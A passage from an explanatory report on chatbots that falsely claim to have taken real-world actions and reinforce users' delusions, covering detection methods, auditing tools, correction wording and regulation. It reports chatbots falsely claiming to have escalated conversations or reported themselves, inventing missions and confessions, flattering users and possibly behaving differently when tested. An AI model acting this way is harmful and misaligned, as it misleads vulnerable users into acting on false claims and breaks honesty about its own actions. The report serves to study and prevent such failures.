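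Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tools that had never run, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean replies. But the six types of error were equally common in the test, and their detection rates average about 87%, so the overall figure may be a little high. The check added about 12 milliseconds to a reply.

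A lookup should catch every missing receipt, so the misses probably happen earlier, when the software fails to recognise a sentence as a claim about a tool. NabaOS asks the model to label its own claims, and models complied 85% to 92% of the time. A planted error may be easier to recognise than a vague "I've let them know" in a long, emotional reply.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough system called Sauron, developed at Scale AI. Sauron examines both the log and the final state of the user's files and accounts. One model searches for evidence, and a separate check compares each finding with its source before Sauron can use it in a verdict. In the paper's example, an agent tells its user "Done—report updated". The report gives the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the log adds up to $1,832.48.

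The researchers tested several checkers on 637 pairs of agent runs. Each pair had one run with a planted fault and one clean run from the same episode.

| Checker | What it reads | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Reply, and searches of the log and final state | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | Reply only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with log | Reply and the full log | 84% | 13% |
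| Gandalf with log | Reply, final state and the full log | 74% | 7% |

Autorubric, a judge model, flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones when it read only the chatbot's reply. Giving it the log of tool calls helped most. But a logged call may have run without changing anything. On faults of that kind, Autorubric with the log again flagged more clean runs than faulty ones, while Sauron separated the two perfectly by comparing the log with the final state. For an email, this means checking the sent folder as well as the logged call.

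Sauron took about 30 seconds and cost 21 cents per run in this test. That is fine for auditing an agent's work, but it would be slow in a chat. Both systems also require tool calls to inspect. A chatbot without tools is easier to check, because any claim to have sent something is false. A list of ChatGPT's tools would have been enough to show that it couldn't escalate Allan Brooks's conversation as it had promised.

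### Judge models that read the conversation

A judge model can use the earlier conversation to decide whether a sentence belongs to a story, or whether "it's done" refers to an email or a poem. A log can't show either. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a judge that screens each message along with all the earlier dialogue. It checks for signs of a one-sided emotional bond rather than false claims, but the same method could be used for steps 1 to 3 of the procedure. The paper is a feasibility study, so its results can't show how well such a judge would work on millions of real chats.

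A judge that reads a whole conversation may be less accurate when the conversation is long, and Brooks's transcript runs to about a million words. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models became less accurate as their inputs grew longer, and when the relevant evidence lay near the middle. But a judge that reads only the last few messages may miss the point at which a story began or the user's question about whether it was real.

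The parasocial study has its judge score each message several times. This can expose an erratic judge, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied much more. To check accuracy, the researchers also compared the judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order.

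That result covers 12 behaviours and doesn't carry over to every label. For example, the judge that Moore and colleagues used raised many false alarms for misrepresented abilities, so a judge meant for real-world claims needs to be tested on those claims.

### Searching for outside evidence

Retrieval-based fact checks search for text relevant to a claim and compare the two. They can establish whether an agency exists or whether a cited page contains what the chatbot attributes to it. When NabaOS can't record an agent's internal tool calls, it checks the agent's sources this way, opening every web address the agent cites. It caught 78.4% of invented sources. Some websites block automated visits and others change their pages, so a failed check doesn't prove that the chatbot made up the source.

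The comparison is also difficult. Basu tested a simple version that measured how close each claim was in meaning to the text a tool had returned. It caught 52% of the planted errors and flagged 18% of the clean replies, often because a correct claim was worded differently from the tool's text. The method could also miss a false claim that shares most of its words with that text, such as "agents are outside" when the tool returned "no agents are outside".

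Real details in an invented story can mislead a fact-checker as well as a user. A fact-checker that counted confirmed details might have given Gavalas's mission a fairly good score, because the storage site existed and a search for a secret flight would have found nothing to contradict the story. A fact-checker should instead give more weight to the claims the user is about to act on. Gavalas's errand depended on the truck, so the claim about the truck would count for more than the address.

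### Signals from inside the model

Software that runs the model can also examine the calculations behind a reply. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations h and computes

score = w · h + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, and the probe flags a reply when the score passes a threshold. The Assistant Axis works in a similar way, but it measures how far a model has drifted from its usual persona. Lu and colleagues did not test it as a detector of false claims. A model can still falsely report sending an email while keeping a calm, helpful persona.

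Whether a probe can detect a false claim depends on why the model made it. A probe might pick up a signal if the model represents "I sent it" as false while writing it, but there may be no such signal if the model wrongly represents a missing tool as available. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give to outsiders.

The model's uncertainty is simpler to measure. At each token, it can be expressed as the entropy of the probabilities p for the possible next tokens:

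H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. Basu tested a classifier that combined entropy with the number of claims and tool mentions in a reply. It detected 68% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of clean replies. It caught 72.4% of errors in English but only 55.1% in Chinese. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. "I've sent it" is a stock phrase, so a model may give every word a high probability whether or not anything was sent.

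### Adler's test of the Brooks transcript

In April 2025, the month before Brooks began his long conversation, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a set of 25 classifiers, each a language model instructed to look for a particular sign. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that some check a whole conversation for problems such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. Others check for narrower cues, such as the chatbot using pet names.

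Steven Adler later ran classifiers from this work on Brooks's transcript. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness". OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations. Adler complained to Nolan (2025), in an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company had tools that could detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

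Adler has a strong case that OpenAI could have noticed the pattern. The classifiers were public, and the pattern ran through most of a very long conversation, so even a fairly crude measure would have picked it up. But Adler chose a transcript he already knew had gone wrong. To use the classifiers to flag conversations, OpenAI would need to know how many harmless ones score just as high. For example, someone who asks for encouragement with a novel might receive a lot of agreement and praise.

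The two percentages also measure flattery, not invented actions. The sentence "I'm going to escalate this conversation" contains no praise, so it could pass both classifiers, but comparing it with the tool list would catch it. Brooks's case required both the flattery classifiers and the comparison with the tool list.

The clearest signal came from Brooks himself, so OpenAI did not need a classifier to find his case. He wrote to the company's support team, described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the chat. Nolan reports that OpenAI sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to its Trust & Safety team. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

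### One true case in 10,000 messages

A detector with impressive test results can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare. Let b be the share of messages that are true cases, r the detector's recall and a the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Its precision is

precision = r × b / (r × b + a × (1 − b))

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is a true case, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. In a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 true cases but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are right, about one in 106.

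The starting rate is invented but realistic for a rare problem. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to an article on chatbot psychosis from Santa Clara University. That estimate covers signs of illness in users, not false claims by the chatbot. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI does not describe in detail how it identified such exchanges, so outsiders can't tell how many of its flags were correct.

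A second check of the flagged messages can help a great deal, provided that it makes different mistakes.

| Checks on a million messages | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A second with the same accuracy that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| A second with the same accuracy and independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |

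Asking the same judge model again is a poor second check. A tool log is better for claims about actions because it doesn't depend on how the reply sounds. People can also review flags, but reading 10,094 messages at one a minute would take about 168 hours.

Scoring whole conversations can help too. Suppose the million messages form 10,000 conversations of 100 messages, and the 100 true cases all fall in ten of them, ten in each. Flagging every conversation with at least one suspicious message would be hopeless, because random false alarms would affect

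1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

of the harmless ones. If the rule requires six flagged messages, it still catches all ten bad conversations in nearly every case and wrongly flags only about five others. About two in three flagged conversations would then be real cases.

This assumes that false alarms occur at random, but a user writing a spy novel may set off the detector in every chapter. The rule would also miss an isolated false assurance, such as the message telling Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over. Even one such message can be dangerous, so each claim of real-world action needs its own check.

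### Fiction, real actions and real investigations

The most common innocent explanation for a claim like "I ran the plate" is that the user and the chatbot agreed to write fiction. If a user asks for a thriller about a hacker, the checker should not flag the hacker's claims as false. But the agreement doesn't cover everything that follows. A photo of a real car, a real address or an instruction to go somewhere tonight suggests that the conversation is no longer just fiction, and the checker should go back to step 2. If the user asks whether any of it is real, the chatbot's answer counts as a statement of fact, even if everything before it was fiction.

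With agents, a checker may instead reject a true claim. If an agent with an email tool truthfully reports that it has written to a landlord, a checker that wrongly marks the report as false could lead the tenant to send the letter again. Applying requirements too strictly is a known source of such errors. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with human judgments on another test and found that nearly three-quarters arose because Sauron applied a requirement more strictly than people did.

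Some users really are under investigation or have a stalker, so a checker that treats every claim of surveillance as a delusion will sometimes be wrong about someone who needs a lawyer or protection. Gavalas was a defendant in a criminal case in 2025, so the authorities did have records about him, although this doesn't support Gemini's story of agents following his car. When Sauron runs out of time or evidence, it marks a requirement as not met. That default makes sense for grading an agent's work but not for checking a surveillance claim, which should stay marked as unsupported rather than false.

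Detection also requires software, and sometimes staff, to read private conversations. In the example with one detector, nearly 10,000 harmless messages per million could be sent to a reviewer. This may especially upset people who already fear being watched. Log comparison is less intrusive because software can do it automatically and delete the text. Judging a slow change in someone's beliefs requires reading far more of the conversation. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues could examine each chat only on its own because of privacy restrictions, so a story that a user carried from one chat to the next could have looked like several unrelated, milder conversations.

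### Tests with simulated users

Developers can test for false claims before users see them. Adler argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI lacked the right tests when ChatGPT became sycophantic in 2025, so it didn't know the model was breaking the company's rules by flattering users.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of this work. An auditor model plays users and simulates tools in multi-turn conversations with the model under test. A separate judge model then scores the transcripts for concerning behaviour such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, The Decoder reports. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

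Petri explores widely, so it suits developers who don't yet know what is wrong with a model. Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a model shows one behaviour that the researcher has described. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and any examples, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, each with a simulated user and a setting.
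3. It plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the model under test.
4. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Bloom then reports the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for "delusional sycophancy" and three other behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To validate the scores, they secretly instructed models to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom separated nine of the altered models from the normal ones. In the tenth case, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to.

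Delusional sycophancy only partly overlaps with real-world claims. A researcher could give Bloom a more exact target, such as "claims to have contacted someone without using a tool". This would be unusually easy to score in a simulation, because the tester controls all the tools and knows which calls took place.

A good result needs careful reading. If a model made no false claims in 300 independent conversations, its true rate in such conversations could still be as high as about 1%, because

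(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester's skill also matters. In one of Bloom's experiments, GPT-5 played the user and barely brought out a trait in the altered model, so the altered and normal models' scores differed by only about 1 point. The gap was about 6 points when other models played the user. A low score can mean that the model is safe or that the simulated user was unconvincing.

Models may also behave differently if they notice a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the conversations more realistic, along with 70 scenarios. But testers usually reach a model through the developer interface, which leaves out the app's own instructions and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the developer interface with the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

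### What a user or relative can check

A user can ask the chatbot which tool it used, when, and what the tool returned. The answer doesn't prove the claim, because the chatbot can invent that too. When Brooks demanded evidence that ChatGPT was reporting itself, it falsely replied that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically triggered a critical flag. But a specific answer gives the user something to check. If the chatbot names a database, the product's help pages or settings may show whether the chatbot is connected to one.

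The next step is to look for a record outside the chat, or to ask the supposed recipient, as Adler did when he contacted OpenAI. A user should not test a mission by carrying it out. In an emergency, a user should contact an emergency operator, even if the chatbot has written that help is coming.

Asking about the claim in a new chat can help if the chatbot has no access to the earlier conversation. The user can turn off memory or switch to another company's chatbot, without pasting in the old conversation. A neutral question works best, such as "Can this chatbot look up who owns a car from its number plate?" Both "Prove that my chatbot is lying" and "prove that it's right" encourage the chatbot to agree with the user. The new answer isn't proof either, so it's most useful when it points to something the user can check.

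For many people, another person will be the better check, though the conversation may be hard. A man called David told 404 Media that talking to a friend whom ChatGPT had convinced felt like talking to "a cult member", and that he had no handbook to follow. A relative can start with a smaller question about the chatbot's claim than whether anyone is watching the house, such as "Which register did it search, and can we see the result?" They can then look for the answer together.

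## How false claims can be corrected and prevented

By the time someone discovers that a chatbot's claim is false, the user may have made plans based on it. The woman with the van has an errand at nine o'clock and several weeks of messages about a federal contractor, and she believes a safety team knows about her. If the chatbot corrects only the claim about the van, she may still go to the car park, or sit at home waiting for help that nobody has sent.

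### What a correction has to contain

A correction should list the earlier false statements and explain what the chatbot can and can't do. It should also state what remains unknown, so that the chatbot doesn't replace one guess with another. If the chatbot gave the user a task, it has to withdraw the task. If anyone may be in danger, the reply has to direct the user to a person who can help.

Suppose the woman writes at half past eight that the agents are outside again and that she is about to leave for the car park. The product has no tools. A good reply might read:

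> Please don't go to the car park. I made up that errand, and I haven't arranged anything with anyone. I also told you that I had run the van's plate, that a federal contractor owns it and has been watching your house since March, and that I had sent a report to a safety team. I had no basis for any of that. I can't look up vehicles or contact anyone from this chat. I sent no report, so please don't wait for help because of what I wrote. I don't know who is in the van or why it parks there. This sounds frightening, and my messages may have made it worse. Is there someone you trust who could come over or stay on the phone with you tonight? If someone tries to get in, or you feel you might hurt yourself or anyone else, call 911 now.

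The errand comes first because she is about to leave. The list of false statements is long for a frightened reader, but she may go on believing any item the chatbot leaves out.

The sentence about vehicles and contacts has to match the product's actual tools. A model that guesses at its own abilities can overstate or understate them, so the software should include a list of the tools in the model's context. A chatbot with web search, for example, would have to write that it can search public pages but not vehicle registers.

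The reply doesn't assure her that the street is safe, because the chatbot has no more evidence for that than it had for its claim about the contractor. It suggests involving a friend because another person can look out of the window, and because chatbots can reinforce false beliefs, especially when people use them alone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out.

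### A denial, an apology and a retraction

Chatbots often take claims back in weaker ways. The table compares two of them with a specific retraction.

| Reply | What it leaves her with |
|---|---|
| Flat denial: "Nobody is watching you. There are no agents." | A new claim without a source, which contradicts the old one. The errand still stands |
| Vague apology: "I'm sorry if my earlier messages caused any confusion." | No idea which messages were wrong. The plate search, the report and the errand may all still seem real |
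| Specific retraction: "I told you I had run the plate. I hadn't, and I can't." | A reason to discard the old claim, and a statement about the product that she can check |

In the earlier calculation, three confirmations from the chatbot raised her confidence that someone was watching her from 1% to 88%, because she thought each one multiplied her odds by 9. If she treats a flat denial as a fourth answer from the same source, it divides her odds by 9, from 729:99 to 81:99, and she is still 45% confident.

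A specific retraction can do more because it removes the reason for counting the first three answers. If she accepts that the chatbot never had any information about the van, she removes all three factors of 9, and her estimate returns to 1%.

A user may not accept a chatbot's retraction of its false claims. If she believes the story it told her, she may take the retraction as a sign that the chatbot has been caught. Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas a similar explanation when an expected truck failed to appear. No wording can rule out this interpretation, but a correction that she can check on a help page gives her some evidence besides the chatbot's word.

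The chatbot may also return to the story after retracting it. Luthra found that models that had criticised a simulated user's claims affirmed them again within a few turns. Developers could therefore have the software send the retraction to the model again with every message. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would need testing on long conversations.

### Confessions can be inventions too

When a user asks "why did you lie to me?", the model can draw on the transcript and sometimes its written reasoning, but it has no record of a motive. It might answer "I was testing you" or "my engineers told me to keep you talking" because either reply plausibly continues the conversation, but both would be new claims about hidden actors.

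When ChatGPT confessed to Eugene Torres, it claimed there were twelve other victims, whom it had no way of knowing about. After admitting that Allan Brooks's discovery was false, it assured him that it had reported itself. A confession can be especially convincing because people seldom admit to things that make them look bad unless they are true. This doesn't hold for a language model, which has no reputation to protect in the conversation and can produce a damaging admission as easily as a flattering one.

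A chatbot can safely admit a false claim by stating only what the transcript and the tool log show, such as "I wrote that I had sent a report. I have no way to send one." If the user wants to know why, the chatbot can explain in general terms that a language model can produce such claims even when the events they describe never happened, but it shouldn't offer a more dramatic story.

A chatbot should also avoid making promises it can't keep. It can't guarantee "I'll never do this again", because it normally retains nothing from one chat to the next. It should say "I've flagged this so that it won't happen to anyone else" only if it has used a tool to flag the problem. If a user asks it to report the fault and it has no tool for that, it should say so and name the button or form that the company provides.

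A chatbot that has just admitted inventing surveillance may overcorrect by saying "nobody can read this conversation". That would be false at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff read some flagged conversations. The chatbot could more accurately say that it hasn't alerted anyone, that the company's systems may flag chats for staff to read, and that it can't see whether they have flagged this one.

### Taking the fear seriously without agreeing

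Clinicians have long had to respond to people with delusional beliefs, and *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises their guidance as "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging what the person is going through without agreeing with the false belief, and turning towards coping, safety and professional help. The reply "That sounds frightening" fits this advice, but "You're right to be afraid of them" doesn't, because it accepts that "they" exist.

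The guidance also warns against attacking the belief. In first meetings in acute care, psychiatrists ask what a patient believes and how it affects them, but they are cautious about questioning whether it is true. A blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship that treatment depends on.

A psychiatrist usually hasn't caused a patient's fear of this kind, but the chatbot told the woman about the agents. The chatbot can therefore be blunt about its own statements while staying cautious about her belief. "I had no basis for that" criticises only the chatbot, and "I don't know who is in the van" lets her change her mind without being called deluded. This argument extends the clinical advice to a situation it wasn't written for, and the method hasn't been tested.

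*Lost in Delusion* includes a tactful example of such a reply. In one conversation, a simulated user who was harming herself refused to contact a crisis line because the people there would try to "fix" her. GPT-5.5 acknowledged her wish to be understood but didn't accept the self-harm. It suggested that she begin the call by saying she wanted company and no advice.

### Testing a step that checks for delusion

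Aquilina and colleagues tested how often models manage this, and whether they do better when they assess the user before replying. A Qwen model played 30 fictional users based on features of 40 reported cases. Each user believed that they had a real relationship with the chatbot, that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had a divine mission. The users became more distressed over 16 turns, and talked of harming themselves or others in the last four.

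For comparison, the same people had conversations with the same level of distress but no delusion. In total, there were 4,200 conversations with six models. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how far it confirmed the delusion and how far it enabled harm, and recorded whether it pointed the user towards help. Its ratings agreed well with those of human raters on all three measures.

Without any added step, fewer than 5% of the replies that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gave deluded users scored above zero for confirming the delusion. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. Replies that carried on without addressing the belief also scored above zero.

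The weaker models often recognised that the user was distressed but still didn't help. When the researchers asked the four open models to rate the user's distress, the models chose the highest level for at least 88% of final-phase messages, whether or not the user was deluded. Yet OLMo-3-7B pointed users towards help in 37.2% of its final-phase replies when they were distressed but not deluded, and in 8.3% when they were deluded.

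The researchers then tried seven additions on the four open models. In six, the model first reviewed the conversation in a separate pass, and the software added that review to the system prompt for the reply. Because the same model reviewed the conversation and wrote the reply, the check was less independent than one by a second model would be. The seventh addition was a fixed instruction to take care and avoid reinforcing harmful beliefs. The table gives the results for deluded users.

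| Added before the reply | Confirms the delusion (0–2) | Enables harm (0–2) | Points to help in the final phase | Dismisses feelings (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.49 | 36% | 0.49 |
| Advice on how to reply | 0.88 | 0.50 | 34% | 0.42 |
| Assessment of distress | 0.83 | 0.45 | 38% | 0.46 |
| Assessment of distress, with advice | 0.75 | 0.39 | 43% | 0.50 |
| Assessment of delusion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 39% | 0.66 |
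| Assessment of delusion, with advice | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% | 0.65 |
| Fixed safety instruction | 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Summary of the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 28% | 0.48 |

Assessing the user for delusion and then writing advice worked best. It lowered the score for confirming delusions by about a third, and it was the only addition to show a statistically significant benefit on that score that was specific to deluded users. Without any addition, the models had pointed distressed users to help 47% of the time. Even with this one, they pointed deluded users to help slightly less often than that.

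Advice without an assessment had almost no effect. When the model assessed distress first, the advice was sensible but generic, and only 3.7% of those recommendations for deluded users mentioned anything related to delusion. In one case the advice was to listen and validate the user's emotions, which the model did by telling someone who hadn't eaten for three days not to worry about physical hunger. The models apparently needed to identify the delusional belief before they could avoid going along with it.

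These results address only part of the problem in the case of the woman with the van. The researchers didn't test beliefs about persecution. They measured whether a chatbot goes along with a delusion that the user introduces, not whether it can retract a false belief that it introduced itself. The simulated user also responded to each reply, so a better early reply could make the rest of the conversation easier, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

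The study offers some support for correcting early. In the final phase of delusional conversations, after the model had accepted the user's premises in at least four replies in a row, it pointed users to help 23.9% of the time. After equally long runs with users who were distressed but not deluded, it did so 60.3% of the time. Aquilina and colleagues call the accumulated agreement "narrative debt". Part of the pattern may come from differences between models, since a weak model both accepts more premises and offers less help.

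### Written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The added examples show a model acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas, much as the clinical guidance recommends. A new section discourages language that could isolate users from other people. Gemini's alleged claim that Gavalas's father was a foreign agent would be an extreme example.

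In August 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change is relevant when a user writes that federal agents are outside, and the second when a chatbot claims to have looked up a licence plate. Since September 2025, the Spec has also included a rule that AI agents, which can act outside the chat, should minimise and disclose irreversible actions.

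Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Lines it speaks in role-play that the user has set up don't count as lies. Cases become difficult when the user no longer knows that it is role-play.

Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to Adler, ChatGPT was already breaking OpenAI's rules when it flattered users in 2025. OpenAI says the Model Spec defines how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec "a north star" and introduces a set of tests, released in March 2026, that measure how well models follow it. These tests can show which rules a model breaks, but they come from the company that wrote the rules and trained the model.

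### What changed after retraining

In October 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to better recognise distress and calm conversations where it appears. Later that month, Santa Clara University notes, OpenAI announced that its recent work had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI chose that standard and reported the result itself, and Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

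The share of bad replies that remains after a relative reduction also depends on the share at the start. If 10% of replies had been bad, an 80% reduction would leave 2%. If half had been bad, a 65% reduction would leave 17.5%.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also commits the company to testing future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. These tests should make OpenAI more likely to notice before release if another model encourages delusions. But they only cover how a model responds to the user's state. A chatbot could reply warmly, recommend a doctor and still falsely add "I've alerted our crisis team", so developers also need to test whether models are honest about their actions.

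In OpenAI's own test with a missing search tool, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Moore and colleagues, who are independent of OpenAI, found a similar improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 in their *DelusionEval* tests. Neither comparison measures how well a model retracts a false claim it has already made.

Retraining helps users only if they receive the new model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change at that time to the API that other developers use to access its models. People could therefore still use GPT-4o in another company's app.

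### Instructions and routing

An instruction in the system prompt costs less than retraining and takes effect at once. Tang and colleagues told small models never to claim an action without a tool call behind it, which prevented most of the models' false claims and unkeepable promises. The fixed safety instruction in *Lost in Delusion* was vaguer and had a weaker effect, reducing the average score for confirming delusions from 0.88 to 0.75. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but "don't claim that you've sent a report unless a tool sent it" is easier to follow than a request to be careful.

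Routing means using software to send all or part of a conversation to another model. In 2025 OpenAI began routing sensitive messages, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason before they reply. In October it began sending these messages to the retrained GPT-5 Instant instead, for users on its automatic setting or on a model without reasoning. The company stated that GPT-5 Instant now handled them just as well as the reasoning models and could answer faster, but its release notes include no figures to support this.

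Results from the safer models in the study by Nicholls and colleagues show that switching models can work even in the middle of a delusional conversation. But the router has to detect the problem first. If it detects only acute distress, it could leave a user who calmly asks which car park entrance to use with the model that invented her errand.

### Breaks, resets and ending the chat

A break gives the user time to sleep or talk to someone, but the story is still in the context when she returns. A new chat removes it unless stored memories bring it back. In *Lost in Delusion*, when the software put a summary of the conversation into the system prompt, the models referred users to help less often, and their scores for confirming delusions rose slightly. A new chat that begins with an automatic summary could therefore bring back the story, including the contractor.

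After a chatbot makes a false claim about the real world, the user should be able to see and delete any memories that mention it. The software could also save the correction as a memory, so that a later chat starts with "the assistant invented the contractor" instead of "the user is under surveillance".

Ending the conversation is the most drastic option. Gemini tried it with Gavalas, but the story continued. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models end conversations as a last resort against persistent abuse, but it instructs them not to when a user may be at risk of harming themselves or someone else. That exception makes sense, because cutting off a frightened person halfway through a mission doesn't withdraw the mission. If a product has to stop the chat, the final message should withdraw the task and tell the user how to reach human help.

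Google's redesigned crisis feature in Gemini, announced after Gavalas's family sued, makes it easier to reach a person. But it doesn't correct a false claim about federal agents, and someone who believes the claim may not think they are having a mental health crisis.

### Human review and a report button that works

Trained staff can recognise things that software misses. But none of the actions that OpenAI has described for its reviewers corrects what the chatbot told the user. A user who has spent weeks reading that powerful people want to silence her could take an account ban as confirmation of the story.

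A company that finds an invented mission in a flagged conversation could send the user a message, separate from the chatbot's replies, stating which claims were false. It would have to word the message carefully, because a person who fears surveillance would learn from it that a stranger had read her chat. Sending it is still better than leaving her to act on the claim, especially if the chatbot has told her to be somewhere at a set time.

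Users need a way to start such a review themselves. Brooks wrote to OpenAI but received largely generic replies. A working report button would use ordinary software to send both the user's messages and the chatbot's. It would then show a reference number and a realistic estimate of when to expect an answer. Because the number would come from that software and not from the model, the user could tell a real report from a chatbot's claim to have filed one.

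The button also has to send reports to staff who read them. If staff can read only a fraction of the reports, the company should say so on the screen. Otherwise the product would give the same false assurance as the chatbot.

### Letters and laws

In December 2025, dozens of US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Their requests included independent audits and notices to users who had received harmful outputs, similar to the notices companies send after a data breach. Such notices could reach users who still believe a chatbot's false claim and so would never ask for a correction. The letter created no new legal duty.

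New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human where a reasonable person might mistake it for one, and must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Both laws apply to companion chatbots, and whether that includes a general assistant depends on each law's definition.

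These laws would have done little to correct the claim about the van, because the woman knows she is talking to a machine and believes it can search databases partly for that reason. Gemini reminded Gavalas more than once that it was a language model, but the missions resumed.

Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by four researchers, goes further than the two state laws in some respects. It recommends limits on sycophancy, independent evaluators, reports on safety performance, and access to models for outside auditors, who could then check figures such as OpenAI's 65–80%. But none of its nine recommendations specifically addresses chatbots that claim to have acted when they haven't. A rule against that would be comparatively easy to enforce, because a tool log can show whether the action took place.

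### What corrections can cost

Frequent corrections would ruin much fiction. A novelist who has asked for a spy story doesn't want a reminder after every line of dialogue that the chatbot can't search a vehicle register. The chatbot can wait to interrupt until the story involves the user's real life. Often a single sentence outside the story is enough, and the writing can continue. OpenAI has had a stricter rule for teenagers since December 2025. Its models should refuse violent immersive role-play with them altogether, which will prevent some harmless stories as well as some dangerous ones.

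People can also have good reasons to be afraid. A user with a violent former partner may really have seen the same car three times, and a chatbot that treats her as deluded could discourage her from seeking protection. A specific retraction withdraws only what the chatbot invented, so she can still take her own observations to the police or a lawyer. The chatbot shouldn't ask her to gather more evidence, since that could put her in danger if the threat is real and make her more afraid if it isn't.

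Weak models often mistake distress for delusion when they check messages automatically. In *Lost in Delusion*, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not deluded. One simulated user, a worried daughter arguing with her sister, wanted to use sage and lavender oil during her mother's hospital treatment and felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. The model classified this as a messianic delusion and began to question her reasons.

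Classifiers differ greatly in how many delusional messages they miss and how many other messages they wrongly flag. If 20 of 1,000 messages from distressed users were delusional and the study's error rates held, Llama-3.1-8B would flag about 626 messages, 18 of them correctly. Qwen3-30B would flag about 45, 16 of them correctly. It would miss two more delusional messages than Llama-3.1-8B but spare nearly 580 people an unnecessary challenge. OLMo-3-7B flagged too few messages, missing 80% of the delusional ones in the study.

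Even a correct challenge can leave someone feeling dismissed. The assessment of delusion with advice raised the score for dismissing feelings from 0.49 to 0.65, although human raters agreed poorly on that measure. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two safest models in the study, scored as more dismissive than GPT-5.5, which was about equally safe. This suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to dismiss someone's feelings to avoid endorsing a delusion.

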